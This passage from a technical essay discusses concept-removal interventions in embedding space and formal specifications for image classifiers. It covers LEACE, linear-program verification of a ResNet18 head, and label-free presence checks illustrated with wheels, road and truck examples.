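Subtraction makes wheels look necessary for the prediction only because it also removes more than half of the road. Keeping road fixed gives the right answer here, since taking the wheels off a truck leaves the road where it is. But keeping every concept fixed would be wrong. Wheels often have metal rims, so removing them should make the picture a little less metallic.

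The right method therefore depends on what else would change in the scene, which we can't determine from the embedding alone. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) describes an image-editing method that prompts a model to identify which other concepts change along with the edited one. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* instead makes the concept directions orthogonal, and reports that removing a concept then has less effect on correlated ones. Orthogonal directions suit wheels and road better than wheels and metal, because removing the wheels from a scene also removes their metal but leaves the road.

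The new embedding may also match no real image. If the second coordinate never exceeds 1 in the training photographs, (0, 1.25) is outside the range of the training embeddings. The head still returns a class, but that class may be poor evidence of how the network classifies real trucks without wheels. An edited image may look odd, but its embedding is at least one that the encoder produced.

### Can a specification include the intervention?

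Mozumder and colleagues write a formula that includes an edit to the image. In simplified form, if a network meets its requirement on an image, it must also meet it after an irrelevant feature is changed. They test this formula on generated images. Proving it would mean accounting for the image generator as well as the network, which is far beyond current verifiers.

If the removal happens in the embedding, a proof looks feasible. Orthogonal removal and LEACE are affine, and so are the maps to and from CLIP's space. For a fixed method, the embedding after removal is therefore

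w′ = Rw + s

where R is a matrix and s is a vector. A counterexample to "if wheels are removed, truck is no longer predicted" is an embedding w in the box for which "truck" wins at both w and w′. With ResNet18's linear head, both conditions are linear, so the search is still a linear program and should take about as long as the proofs that Mangal and colleagues attempted.

The solver would have to allow w′ to leave the box. In the road example, removing the wheels sets w₁ to 0, but the box's lower bound for w₁ is 0.7. If w′ had to stay inside the box, there would be no counterexamples and the specification would hold trivially. If w′ can leave the box, the proof depends on how the head behaves in a part of the space that may contain no photographs. The proof would also hold only for the chosen removal method.

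It is also doubtful that a good classifier should satisfy this specification, because a truck whose wheels are hidden behind a low wall is still a truck. Suppose the truck score is the larger of w₁ (wheels) and w₃ (road), the cat score is 0.5, and an embedding has w₁ = w₃ = 0.9. Removing either concept alone doesn't change the class, but removing both does. Testing one concept at a time would therefore suggest that the classifier uses neither. The contrastive explanations of Canizales and colleagues can handle this case because they may contain several concepts.

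A more reasonable requirement is that removing wheels must reduce the truck score's lead over every other class by at least some amount t. This requirement is also linear for ResNet18. It measures the effect of removing the whole concept, whereas TCAV's derivative measures the effect of a very small change. In a concept bottleneck model, one could remove wheels by setting the wheels score to 0, as when a person corrects a concept.

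### Why check for presence at all?

Dankworth and colleagues point out that a network can comply with a rule without using it, but a violation is more informative. If a classifier labels a photograph "truck" even though the concept score for ears is higher than the score for wheels, and those scores are right, then the classifier doesn't always need wheels to score higher than ears to predict "truck".

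A presence check can expose the road classifier with the right photographs. A cat sitting on a road might have the embedding (0.1, 0.8, 0.9). The classifier labels it "truck" although ears score higher than wheels, so the specification fails. A photograph of a truck in a field would not expose the classifier, because it doesn't predict "truck" and the implication is therefore true. An ordinary accuracy test would also count the cat as an error, but only if someone had labelled the photograph. The specification needs no label, so a developer can run it on any large collection of images and inspect the failures.

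The violation gives the developer a particular photograph to investigate, for example by replacing the road with grass and checking whether the prediction changes. The violation itself doesn't show that the road is the cause.
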